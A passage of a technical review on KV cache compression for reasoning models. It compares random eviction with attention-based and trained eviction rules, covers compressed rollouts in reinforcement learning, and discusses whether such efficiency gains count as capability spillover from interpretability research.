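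Random eviction still lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 by 6.5 points and lengthened its traces from 5,300 to 7,100 tokens. The competing methods lowered the score more and lengthened the traces further, to 14,200 tokens with SnapKV.

### Keeping the question

The 31 wins are weak evidence of how the methods rank, because random eviction always keeps the whole question, while SnapKV, R-KV and VaSE can delete parts of it. The researchers therefore reran the tests with the same prompt protection for every method, and included a simple window that keeps only the most recent tokens.

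| Method | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500, unprotected (%) | Protected (%) | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond, unprotected (%) | Protected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.9 | 87.4 | 43.4 | 67.8 |
| Recent tokens only | 24.6 | 84.3 | 32.3 | 65.8 |
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 44.2 | 66.7 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 66.4 |

With no tokens protected, random eviction scored 45.9 percent on MATH-500, far below the methods that rank tokens. Protecting the question, which takes up less than a tenth of the cache on this benchmark, raised random eviction's score by more than 41 points and put it ahead of those methods. The method that keeps a window of recent tokens gained even more.

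SnapKV gained much more than R-KV from protecting the prompt because it otherwise kept less of it. In logs of what each method kept, only 32 to 42 percent of the prompt's tokens survived in at least one head under SnapKV, depending on the model and task, compared with 55 to 91 percent under R-KV. A comparison between a method that protects the prompt and one that doesn't can therefore measure mostly the effect of protection. The Salesforce team says this is why random eviction did badly in earlier studies, including the one by Liu and colleagues.

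The cleanest comparison is between random eviction and TriAttention, which always keeps the prompt. Across the four models and all the tasks, the gap ranged from 2.8 points in TriAttention's favour to 2.9 points in random eviction's, and averaged zero. The researchers also added prompt protection to the other three rivals in nine combinations of model and task, and none of the 27 resulting scores was higher than random eviction's. They did not run a formal equivalence test, so small differences in either direction remain possible.

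Even when the question was protected from eviction, SnapKV, which ranks tokens by recent attention, scored 4.5 points below random eviction on MATH-500. This may be because ranking by attention keeps several copies of the same statement, as Cai and colleagues observed, while random eviction spreads the budget over the whole trace. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### Two kinds of redundancy

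The paper argues that random eviction works because a reasoning trace contains spare copies of what the model needs. Some are in the text, because the model restates results as it works. Others are in the cache, because a token evicted from one KV head may survive in another head of the same layer.

To study the copies across heads, the researchers planted a made-up fact, such as "Let zq = 4729", in MATH-500 traces from Qwen3-4B. They asked the model for the value 1,536 tokens later, after 15 rounds of eviction. In each layer, they chose which of the eight KV heads would keep the fact, and they deleted it from the others.

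| KV heads holding the fact | Traces in which the model gave the value (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single head | 3 |
| Best two | 60 |
| Three | 83 |
| All eight | 99 |

The second-best head alone retrieved the value in only 1 percent of traces, so two heads together did far better than the sum of their separate results. The fact also didn't need to stay in one piece. When the researchers split its tokens among the heads so that no two consecutive tokens were in the same head, the model retrieved it in 33 percent of traces, compared with 39 percent when the same amount of the fact remained as an intact sentence.

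However, copies across heads seem to contribute little on real problems. In another test, the researchers used the same random draw for every head, so all heads kept the same tokens. Qwen3-4B scored 87.1 percent on MATH-500, compared with 87.4 percent with separate draws. With the budget halved to 512 tokens, the scores were 78.8 percent with the shared draw and 78.9 percent with separate draws. The scores were this close even though at least one head still held 78 percent of the tokens written 1,000 to 2,000 tokens earlier with separate draws, compared with 16 percent with the shared draw.

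That leaves repetition in the text as the likely explanation for the benchmark results. The researchers did not measure this repetition but inferred its role from Cai and colleagues' findings about repetitive traces and from random eviction, which does well on benchmarks but fails when a model has no chance to restate something. A direct test would be to count how often a model uses a value that it last stated more than a full cache budget of tokens earlier.

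### Facts stated only once

A passcode test shows the failure clearly. The researchers stated the passcode only once in a trace and asked for it after 57 rounds of eviction. By then, under random eviction, a given head has only about a 3 percent chance of still holding any given passcode token.

| Method | Traces in which the model gave the passcode (%) |
|---|---|
| R-KV | 83.6 |
| VaSE | 34.4 |
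| TriAttention | 1.6 |
| SnapKV | 0.4 |
| Random | 0.0 |

Scoring tokens can therefore preserve information that random selection loses. Attention probably doesn't explain R-KV's success here, because SnapKV ranks tokens by attention alone and almost always lost the passcode. R-KV also penalises keys that resemble other keys, which favours an unusual string of digits.

TriAttention matched random eviction on the benchmarks and did almost as badly on the passcode. R-KV did best on the passcode but worse on most benchmarks. Mathematics problems evidently rarely require a model to remember something it mentioned once, thousands of tokens earlier. An agent may often need to recall a file name or a customer's instruction that it read early in a long task, and the researchers advise against random eviction for such work.

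Code may be an intermediate case. TriAttention beat random eviction on LiveCodeBench by 2.3 points with Qwen3-14B and 2.8 with Qwen3-32B. The prompts average 557 tokens, about six times as many as on MATH-500, and the longest take up half the budget. Prompt length alone can't explain the gap, because both methods keep the prompt. A program may define a name once and use it much later, which would make code more like the passcode test, but the researchers have not checked this.

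### What the scoring costs

Random eviction needs no extra pass over the cache to compute scores. The researchers measured the benefit in vLLM on one H200, a data-centre GPU with more memory than the H100. Each request had a 1,000-token prompt and an output of about 32,000 tokens, and the cache budget was 2,048 tokens. The GPU handled up to 128 requests at once, or up to 96 with Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Full cache (tokens per second) | TriAttention | Random | Gain over TriAttention |
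|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,296 | 1,494 | 2,046 | 37% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 780 | 1,212 | 1,737 | 43% |
| Qwen3-14B | 925 | 1,303 | 1,819 | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 346 | 700 | 923 | 32% |

The gain of 32 to 43 percent depends as much on the software as on the scoring rule. With a single request, the two methods finished within about 1 percent of each other. In a full batch, vLLM compresses about two requests at every decoding step while the others wait. On Qwen3-14B, scoring with TriAttention added about 15 milliseconds to each wait. Software that scored tokens in the background could remove much of this delay.

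Compression helped only because the outputs were long. With outputs of 8,000 tokens, random eviction produced 52 to 96 percent as many tokens per second as the full cache, and TriAttention was even slower. Qwen3-4B writes about 5,300 tokens on a MATH-500 problem, so an operator with this setup would probably lose money by compressing the cache on those problems.

The throughput test also fixed the output length, but on LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-32B, random eviction led to 18,400 tokens per answer and TriAttention to 12,800. Random eviction's answers were 44 percent longer, which outweighs its 32 percent gain in throughput, so TriAttention would take less processing time per answer as well as being more accurate.

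### Long documents

Four months earlier, Garcia (2026) had run a similar control for questions about long documents in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*. The answers were at most 128 tokens long, and nearly all of the cache came from the prompt. Garcia compared seven eviction rules, including H2O, SnapKV and random choice, on 162 questions. The score was F1, which measures an answer's word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

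Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.315 with a full cache. With the cache limited to 256 tokens, about 13 percent of the prompt, no eviction rule scored above 0.038. Garcia then reserved a tenth of the cache for the start of the prompt and a tenth for the most recent tokens, which initially include the end of the question. The scores for H2O and SnapKV rose to 0.290, the score for a rule that evicts the least recently used token rose to 0.282, and the score for random eviction rose from 0.027 to 0.250.

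Protection again had a much larger effect than the choice of score, but ranking helped somewhat. Random eviction trailed the least-recently-used rule by 0.031, more than the 0.02 margin Garcia had set for treating two rules as equivalent. The gap disappeared with 512 tokens. On Mistral-7B, attention-based scores beat the least-recently-used rule by 0.011 to 0.021. A document states many facts only once, so ranking should matter more here than in a repetitive reasoning trace.

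A small pilot by Garcia suggests why ranking tokens by attention fails to protect a prompt. In 30 examples, the first token received about 75 percent of the attention that went to the start of the text. The other tokens around the edges of the prompt received less than half of what they would have if attention were spread evenly. A rule that ranks by attention would therefore keep the first token, which acts as an attention sink, and discard the instructions beside it.

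### Rival scores

Later papers claim better ranking rules, and they differ in whether they test against random eviction. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AvoKV-E*, rank tokens by three quantities: recent attention P, similarity to the closest other key R, and length of the value vector V. They convert each to a percentile rank among the tokens that could be evicted, so that no quantity dominates because of its scale:

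score(i) = 0.1 × P(i) − 0.9 × R(i) + 0.05 × V(i)

Unlike R-KV, AvoKV-E uses only the closest match, so one duplicate is enough to lower a token's score. It also protects new tokens for 8 to 32 steps. On MATH-500 with the distilled Llama 8B model and 512 tokens, it scored 81.4 percent, compared with 76.6 for R-KV and 75.6 for the researchers' own version of ThinKV. With 1,024 tokens, its lead over R-KV was 1.4 points, which could be chance because the model attempted each problem only once.

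These tests don't resolve the objection in *Random Attention*. Yu and colleagues include no random baseline, and AvoKV-E protects only the first four tokens of the prompt, so its lead might come from losing less of the question. The paper also doesn't show that attention is a useful part of the score, because the researchers never tested the score without the attention term. Removing the similarity term lowered results by 6 to 8 points, and removing the value term lowered them by about 2 or 3.

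Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows that attention does help predict which tokens matter to the model's predictions. They deleted 5,440 cached tokens from AIME traces one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. Attention alone ranked a damaging token above a harmless one about 89 percent of the time, and the full AvoKV-E score did so 90 percent. This is compatible with the success of random eviction, since losing a token can disturb the next predictions without changing the final answer if the model can recover from a restatement elsewhere.

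*Random Attention* left out methods that train a scorer for each model. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, present one and do compare it with prompt-protected random eviction. (This is not the Gu of the attention-sink paper.) Their scorer is a small network that reads the model's internal vector for a token and produces a gate g, a positive number that scales the token's attention weight during training:

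weight on token i ∝ exp(q · kᵢ / √d) × gᵢ

If all the gates are equal, they cancel out in the softmax, and the model behaves as it would with a full cache. Because the model was trained with full attention, training a scorer only to predict text well produces nearly equal gates, which are useless for ranking. The researchers prevented this in two ways. They fixed the gates of the first four and latest 128 tokens at one and made the rest share a limited total. They also trained the scorer to reproduce the full-cache model's predictions, so that it would not learn to correct that model's mistakes.

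They tested the trained scorer on Qwen3-8B:

| Method | MATH-500, 1,024 tokens (%) | MATH-500, 512 tokens (%) | AIME 2025, 2,048 tokens (%) | AIME 2025, 1,024 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 83.2 | 83.2 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Trained scorer | 82.4 | 79.4 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Random | 86.9 | 78.4 | 38.8 | 22.1 |
| TriAttention | 86.3 | 75.8 | 38.3 | 19.2 |
| R-KV | 81.1 | 60.5 | 22.9 | 12.1 |

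Random eviction again did at least as well as TriAttention and R-KV, which supports the Salesforce result on another model. But the trained scorer beat random eviction by more than 20 points on AIME, and its traces were also shorter, at 18,200 tokens compared with 23,200 for the larger budget. So ranking can matter a great deal in reasoning when the signal is good enough.

The MATH-500 figures are less reliable. Runs with the full cache and the trained scorer had a limit of 16,384 new tokens, while the others had a limit of about 32,000. This may be why random eviction appears to beat the full cache. On AIME the limits were almost the same, so they can't explain the large gap. But the methods also used different prompts and sampling settings, and a controlled comparison would show whether those differences contributed to the gap.

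The AIME budgets were also tighter than those in *Random Attention*, at about 11 and 6 percent of the average full-cache output instead of a quarter. But the Salesforce team found that random eviction did as well as TriAttention on mathematics and science even at 16-fold compression, so a tight budget alone doesn't make ranking useful, and the training seems to be the reason it helped here.

Gu and colleagues also compare their method with a window of recent tokens, which scored only 12.1 percent on AIME. The window had no rule for keeping the question, so the comparison has the flaw *Random Attention* identified. Their scorer has no such rule either, which suggests it learned to keep what it needed from the question.

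### What the analysis contributed

These results undercut the claim that eviction works in reasoning models because it ranks by attention, but they don't show that studying traces was useless. Hu and colleagues protected the prompt in RaaS because their attention maps showed the model attending to the question again after long gaps. In the Salesforce tests, protecting the prompt mattered more than any of the scores.

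Prompt protection can also be justified without attention maps. The Salesforce researchers, who don't cite RaaS, justify it on the simpler grounds that the question appears only once and the model can't recover it after eviction. TriAttention also protects the prompt, although its score is based on the geometry of queries and keys.

Cai and colleagues' score did no better than random choice once both methods kept the question, but the repetition they documented is the best available explanation for why random choice works. That explanation also predicts where random choice should fail, and the passcode test confirmed the prediction.

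*Random Attention* doesn't test RaaS, LazyEviction or ThinKV, so the random control has not covered every rule based on attention analysis. RaaS would be the simplest to check. The test would keep its prompt protection and replace its timestamps with random numbers. Checking ThinKV would require shuffling its labels, a test missing from its paper.

The order of publication limits how much of this work could have come from interpretability research. RaaS and R-KV both appeared in 2025 before *Thought Anchors*, so its findings can't have prompted either rule. Their designers did their own analysis to save memory. ThinKV came later that year and cites *Thought Anchors* for the tests it borrowed. *Random Attention*, *AvoKV-E* and the gating paper do not cite *Thought Anchors*. Yu and colleagues cite ThinKV, but only as a baseline, and do not use its sorting of thoughts.

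## Testing whether cheaper inference raises capability

A smaller cache by itself doesn't make a model more capable. An operator can keep the money it saves or spend it on longer reasoning, more attempts at each problem, or more training. Researchers have tried all three uses, and how to interpret their results depends on what they held fixed.

### Three outcomes and how to measure them

Compressing the cache may lower the cost of inference without changing accuracy. To show this, researchers run a model on the same questions with a full and a compressed cache, check that accuracy is the same, and compare the cost per correct answer.

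One way to test whether compression raises capability is to compare accuracy at a fixed budget. The model is run with a compressed cache and with a full cache, using the same machine time or memory per problem and the settings that give each version its best accuracy. Researchers repeat this at many budgets and plot the best accuracy at each one. Compression helps if its curve lies above the curve for the full cache.

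These two outcomes often reflect the same improvement. If a compressed model needs half as much memory as the full-cache model to reach 60 percent accuracy, it will usually also score higher when both get the same amount. But the full-cache model may catch up once it has more memory. Compression raises the best achievable accuracy only if the compressed model's accuracy levels off at a higher point as memory increases.

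Finally, training with less compute per rollout could yield a better model. A direct test would give two training runs the same number of GPU-hours. One run would compress its rollouts and use the saved time for more or longer ones. Researchers would then test both models on new problems with the same cache. If both runs instead use the same rollouts and produce equally good models, the experiment shows only that training can take fewer GPU-hours.

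### Several answers in the memory of one

A simple way to use freed memory is to sample several answers to a problem and choose the most common one. On the distilled Llama 8B model, the full cache for a 32,000-token trace takes 4.2 GB. If compression shrinks each cache to a seventh of its size, seven traces fit in the same space.

Suppose a benchmark has two kinds of problem. On 70 percent of them, each trace has a 0.7 chance of being right, and on the rest the chance is 0.3. To keep the example simple, all wrong traces for a problem give the same wrong answer. With an odd number of traces n, each with a chance p of being right:

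chance that the vote is right = Σₖ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where k runs from (n + 1) ÷ 2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k traces out of n.

| Traces | Cache per trace (GB) | Easier problems (%) | Harder problems (%) | All problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 70.0 | 30.0 | 58.0 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 78.4 | 21.6 | 61.4 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 83.7 | 16.3 | 63.5 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 87.4 | 12.6 | 65.0 |
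| 15 | 0.28 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 68.0 |

The first two extra traces add 3.4 points, while going from seven traces to fifteen adds only 3.0. Returns diminish because voting can only select the answer the model gives most often. On the easier problems, voting soon selects the right answer nearly every time. On the harder problems, the most common answer is wrong, so extra traces make the result worse, and the total cannot exceed 70 percent however many traces are used. In practice, wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes, which raises this ceiling.

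A small loss of accuracy per trace can cancel the gain from voting. If compressing the cache to a seventh of its size lowers the two chances to 0.65 and 0.25, a vote among seven traces scores 58.1 percent, almost the same as one trace with a full cache.

### Hyper-scaling

Łańcucki, Staniszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression*, tested whether a compressed cache can pay for enough extra reasoning to raise accuracy. Their compression method, Dynamic Memory Sparsification (DMS), trains the model to decide which tokens to evict. It simplifies the method in *Dynamic Memory Compression* (2024), which merges tokens in the cache. For each token and KV head, DMS computes:

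evict token t if sigmoid(w · hₜ + b) > 0.5

Here hₜ is the model's internal vector for the token, w and b are learned, and the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The head keeps a marked token for another 256 tokens, which gives the model time to incorporate its content. In tests on a small Llama model, accuracy fell quickly when the model made each decision only at the moment of eviction.

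During training, the compressed model learns to reproduce the original model's predictions while a penalty pushes it to evict more of the cache. Eightfold compression took 700 steps, or about 900 GPU-hours at the speed the researchers report for their 32B model, not counting a preparatory stage.

They applied DMS to distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. For each model they varied the maximum trace length, the number of parallel traces and the compression ratio, then took the best accuracy at each budget. They measured the budget as the total number of cached tokens the model reads while answering, a proxy for time.

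| Benchmark | Average gain over three models (points) | Gain for the 32B model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 5.5 | 7.6 |

The average gain on MATH-500 was only 2.3 points, because the models already scored very well with small budgets. Each gain is the average gap between the two accuracy curves over the budgets they share, so it doesn't show whether compression would help someone who can buy more memory.

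The improvement comes from the extra reasoning. With a single trace and the same maximum length, fourfold compression left accuracy roughly unchanged. The 32B model scored 73.3 percent on AIME with compression and 70.0 without it, a difference of one problem. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 54.8 with compression and 57.0 without it. Eightfold compression lowered the two smaller models' scores by about 3.5 points on average.

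On LiveCodeBench, the researchers counted a problem as solved if any sampled program passed the tests. In the voting example, at least one of seven traces is right 97.5 percent of the time, but the vote is right only 65.0 percent of the time. A user without tests to pick out the working program would gain less than the reported improvement.

Counting cache reads also leaves out the time spent loading the model's weights. Łańcucki and colleagues estimate that the cache accounts for over 80 percent of a decoding step for the 7B model, but they assume a batch of 256 requests. With smaller batches, runs with equal cache reads could take different amounts of time.

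DMS doesn't use attention scores to choose which tokens to keep, though its delay before evicting tokens draws on the earlier finding that models attend heavily to recent text. At equal peak memory, DMS scored 5 to 16 points higher on AIME than the attention-based rule TOVA, but the two were level on MATH-500 with the 32B model. As with the trained scorer of Gu, Yang and colleagues, learning what to keep worked better than ranking by attention.

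### Keeping the question and the latest tokens

A much simpler rule can also allow longer reasoning. In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep only the whole prompt and a window of the latest tokens in the cache. With a 100-token prompt and a window of 4,096, the cache never exceeds 4,196 tokens. The Salesforce researchers had tested much the same rule alongside random eviction.

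Muennighoff and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B 64 times on each problem, without any extra training:

| Window (tokens) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average AIME output (tokens) | GPQA (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 27.7 | 47,643 | 35.9 | 89.8 |
| 4,096 | 33.9 | 29,943 | 37.0 | 91.5 |
| 8,192 | 35.8 | 19,373 | 38.0 | 91.4 |
| Full cache | 34.2 | 19,158 | 37.6 | 91.7 |

The score of 35.8 percent is 1.6 points above the full cache's score, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size even with 64 runs of 30 problems. With a window of 4,096, the AIME outputs were 56 percent longer. Each token took much less time, however, so an answer would still need less than half the GPU time, based on the speeds the researchers measured on 32,000-token sequences.

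They also compared the two versions at equal thinking time, measured in seconds. Prefix Sliding scored higher because it produced more tokens in that time, "not because each token it generates is better". When given room to finish, the versions with larger windows reached about the same accuracy as the version with the full cache. For this model, the method raises accuracy at a fixed time budget without clearly raising the best accuracy the model can reach.

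On LiveCodeBench, the method needed a window of at least 16,384 tokens to match the full cache. The model would begin a function, reason for thousands of tokens in the comments, and return to the function after its beginning had left the window. The method also saves little on short outputs. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, answers averaged 2,086 tokens, so a window of 2,048 rarely dropped anything.

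Attention analysis motivated this method but isn't used when running it. The researchers map average attention over one AIME trace and show that it is high for the prompt and the latest tokens and low in between. Independently of the map, they argue that a model has little use for the working behind a sum once it has the result. Neither this paper nor the one on hyper-scaling cites *Thought Anchors*.

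### Why compressed rollouts disrupt training

Rollouts take up much of the time and memory in reinforcement learning because the model has to generate them one token at a time and keep a separate cache for each rollout. The learner, which updates the weights, can process a finished rollout in a single pass. *Sparse-RL* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that rollouts take about 70 percent of the total time. The batch also has to be small enough to leave memory for the longest rollouts, so a few long answers can keep the GPU from working on others at the same time.

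R-KV proposed using its method in rollouts, but training assumes that the rollouts come from the model it is updating. With a compressed cache, the sampler chooses each token with part of the trace missing, while the learner calculates the token's probability from the full text.

Suppose the cache has lost a number, and the sampler writes a wrong one that it gave a probability of 0.3. The same model might give that token a probability of 0.00002 if it had the full text. Training would then adjust the model for a mistake it would almost never make with the full text. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on R-KV rollouts without correction, its rewards began to fall after about 200 steps.

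### Filtering and reweighting rollouts

Sparse-RL corrects for the mismatch by comparing the two probabilities of every token:

ratio(t) = probability with the full text ÷ probability with the compressed cache

If any token in a rollout has a ratio below 0.0001, Sparse-RL discards the whole rollout. The wrong number above has a ratio of about 0.00007, so Sparse-RL would discard its rollout. In the remaining rollouts, Sparse-RL multiplies each token's contribution to the update by its ratio. If the sampler chose a token with a probability of 0.5, but the token's probability with the full text is 0.25, the token counts half as much.

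Luo and colleagues trained four models for 400 steps on rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens, with a cache budget of 512. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the reduction in stored tokens during training.

| Model | Before training (%) | Full-cache rollouts (%) | R-KV, uncorrected (%) | Sparse-RL with R-KV (%) | Sparse-RL with SnapKV (%) | Cache saved (%) |
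|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 19.6 | 21.2 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.1 | 35.4 | 22.3 | 36.2 | 36.0 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7 | 43.4 | 36.9 | 42.8 | 42.6 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 53.1 | 45.1 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 39 |

The corrections recover most of the performance that compression would otherwise lose. The 1.5B model scored 0.8 points higher than with full-cache training, but the researchers give no margins of error, and a gap that small may be noise. The 7B model lost 1.7 points with R-KV and 4.6 with SnapKV, the largest loss in the table. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume the method will work as well on much larger models.

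Training on compressed rollouts also made the models more accurate under compression. With R-KV and 512 tokens, the 3B model scored 61.8 percent on MATH-500 after Sparse-RL and 54.2 percent after ordinary training. Eviction may therefore reduce accuracy partly because models have not been trained with tokens missing.

### Hiding the same tokens from the learner

*How to Compress KV Cache in RL Post-Training?* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents Shadow Mask Distillation, a method that removes the mismatch between the sampler and the learner. It records which tokens the sampler evicted and hides them from the learner, so both calculate probabilities from the same information. The learner also processes the full text, and a penalty pulls its masked predictions towards its full-text predictions to keep the model from adapting only to a partial view. The researchers estimate that this second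 pass adds less than 10 percent to the training time.

Qwen3-4B, trained with a correction while SnapKV removed half the cache, scored 73.6 percent on GSM8K, compared with 74.5 after full-cache training. Without the correction it scored 64.3 percent, worse than the 72.0 it had before training. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, corrected training always scored slightly below full-cache training. With the 4B model, it scored 0.2 points higher on a test of short summaries and on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, but these differences are too small to be evidence of an improvement.

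The paper's claim to outperform Sparse-RL is less well supported than its comparison with full-cache training. Zhu and colleagues' version of Sparse-RL discarded the 20 percent of rollouts that deviated most, whereas the original discarded about 7 percent with the 3B model. For the Qwen2.5 models, they list mathematics scores for Sparse-RL that are identical to the SnapKV scores Luo and colleagues published. Yet their full-cache scores on GSM8K are 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than in the earlier paper, so the comparison probably mixes two set-ups.

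They also tested how the choice of tokens affects training. On short summaries, SnapKV scored 33.4 on a measure of word overlap, a window of recent tokens scored 31.2, and random choice scored 30.8. This favours choosing tokens by attention, but the text to summarise was in the prompt, and the recent-token rule lost facts from the beginning of that text. The test therefore resembles the work on long documents more than the work on reasoning traces.

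### Spending the savings on longer rollouts

Sparse-RL and Shadow Mask Distillation both show that training can use less memory and produce a model about as good or slightly worse. Neither study used the saved memory for more rollouts to test whether they would produce a better model.

Muennighoff and colleagues came closer to testing this. They compared two training runs that used nearly the same memory. One kept the full cache and limited rollouts to 8,192 tokens, while the other used Prefix Sliding with an 8,192-token window, so its rollouts could run longer. The Prefix Sliding run got higher rewards. Its learner and sampler use the same window, which avoids most of the mismatch between them, although small differences between the two programs remain.

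To fit very long rollouts into the learner's memory, the researchers update the model only on the end of each one. For a trace of 100,000 tokens and a window of 2,048, the learner receives the last 8,192 tokens and trains on the last 2,048. When the researchers controlled for rollout length in a short experiment with a distilled 7B Qwen model, Prefix Sliding performed about as well as the full cache. The higher rewards in the equal-memory test therefore probably came from longer rollouts, which a laboratory with enough memory could also produce with a full cache.

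The models in these training experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and those in the hyper-scaling tests had at most 32 billion, so all were much smaller than the leading systems. Developers of those systems also have other ways to limit the cache. Muennighoff and colleagues list Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 among the models that summarise their context so far and continue from the summary. None of these papers reports that a leading developer trains on rollouts generated with cache eviction, and outsiders can't tell unless the developer reports it.

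## Classifying the spillover

People who accept the same measurements can still disagree about how cache compression affects AI development. Some may think it only cuts costs, and others that cutting costs can't be separated from raising capability. Some would say that interpretability had little to do with it, and others that cheaper access matters even if the frontier doesn't move. More than one of these views can be right because they concern different questions.

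### A cheaper copy of the same model

Compression is arguably cost-reducing because an eviction rule is designed to reproduce the answers a model would give with its full cache. Deleting entries can't add information that the full cache lacked, so a developer with enough memory should do at least as well by keeping the full cache.

In most benchmark results, compressing the cache does not make a model more accurate than it is with a full cache. The main tests in *Random Attention* cover five eviction methods, five sets of tasks and three models, and all 75 compressed scores are below the full-cache score for the same model and task. Removing distracting text could in principle help a model, but the gains over the full cache that some papers report are small and come from few problems. Hyper-scaling raised accuracy by fitting more reasoning into the same budget, but a developer with more money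 could buy the extra reasoning with a full cache.

However, the argument assumes that more memory is available. Every laboratory has a limited number of GPUs, and the leading laboratories use theirs to do things no model has done before.

### When capability depends on spending

Reasoning models tend to become more accurate when they write more, so a laboratory's best result depends partly on how many tokens it can afford to generate. Halving the cost per token therefore has much the same effect as doubling the hardware, which makes cost and capability hard to separate.

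Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how much recent progress went along with higher spending. They fitted the trend in benchmark scores twice, once by date alone and once with the cost of running the benchmark included:

logit(score) = α + β × time + γ × log(cost)

The logit is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which spreads out scores close to 0 or 100 percent. On GPQA-Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once the researchers held cost constant. Cost mattered much less on AIME and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising the cost of inference.

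Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, agrees with him that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs productively. If so, compressing the cache could make some new tasks possible sooner, because longer outputs need larger caches.

This is the strongest reason not to treat "cost-reducing" as a permanent label. But it applies only where memory is a laboratory's main constraint, and compression is an imperfect substitute for hardware because it can lower accuracy and lengthen traces.

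### Whose analysis it was

The size of the benefit doesn't show whether interpretability produced it. Hobbhahn and Chan argued in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023) that interpreting particular networks had led to very few capability gains that would not have happened anyway, and that most advances came from high-level insights combined with trial and error. They were discussing interpretability in general, but cache compression mostly fits their description, since the RaaS and R-KV teams did their own analysis before *Thought Anchors* appeared.

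Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher, counts the study of attention, including attention sinks, as interpretability, though he accepts that much of it was informal. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he credits this work with many fundamental improvements to models. By that standard, the attention maps behind RaaS are interpretability research, and the eviction rule is a product of that research.

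The disagreement is mostly about definitions. Potts defines the field by what researchers do, but whether a use of their work counts as spillover depends on why they did it. An analysis that engineers both carried out and used to save memory is not spillover. ThinKV's use of two tests from *Thought Anchors* does count, because Bogdan and colleagues designed those tests to explain reasoning.

Potts also gives an example of more extensive borrowing, in which the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models such as H3. Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of it. State space models such as H3 replace most or all of a transformer's attention with a fixed-size memory. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, accepted that researchers had credited interpretability with such advances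 but knew of no such advance that had contributed to state-of-the-art models.

### Access and performance effects

A technique can matter a great deal without advancing the frontier. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. In their model, companies that spend heavily on computing discover new capabilities first, and others reach them later as costs fall.

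Their paper covers only the cost of training models. Extending it to the cost of running them is a step they don't take, but the logic carries over. Suppose that accuracy on some task rises by 5 points with every doubling of the spending per question, up to a ceiling of 65 percent, and that compression cuts the cost of the same output to a quarter:

| Spending per question | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
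|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 40 | 50 |
| 4 cents | 50 | 60 |
| 16 cents | 60 | 65 |
| 64 cents | 65 | 65 |

The access effect is the drop in the cost of 60 percent accuracy from 16 cents to 4. The performance effect is the rise in accuracy from 40 to 50 percent for someone who spends 1 cent. The largest spender gains nothing because of the ceiling, so the gap between the top and bottom rows shrinks from 25 points to 15. Without a ceiling, everyone would gain 10 points and the gap would stay the same.

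Pilz and colleagues also relax the assumption that everyone benefits equally. Leading developers often find efficiency improvements first and increasingly keep them private. If some of them already use compact caches, a published eviction rule mainly helps those who trail them. To use the rule, those who trail also need a model they can run themselves. Outsiders can't compress a closed model's cache, so they gain only if its provider lowers the price.

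With wider access, a hospital that can't send records to an outside company might be able to run a better model on its own machine, but so might someone planning a cyberattack. Pilz and colleagues argue that society should use the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to prepare defences. Cheaper serving of open models shortens that time, though only slightly if the saving is small compared with the general fall in prices.

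### How the saving compares with market prices

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47 percent per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year, across five benchmarks. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of OpenAI's o3, which could score 75 percent on GPQA-Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

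The fall in price may be slowing. *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, an article about the Epoch report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, says that the price of reaching a given score fell by 66 percent per quarter at first and by 32 percent per quarter after two years. The later rate is still a nearly fivefold drop per year.

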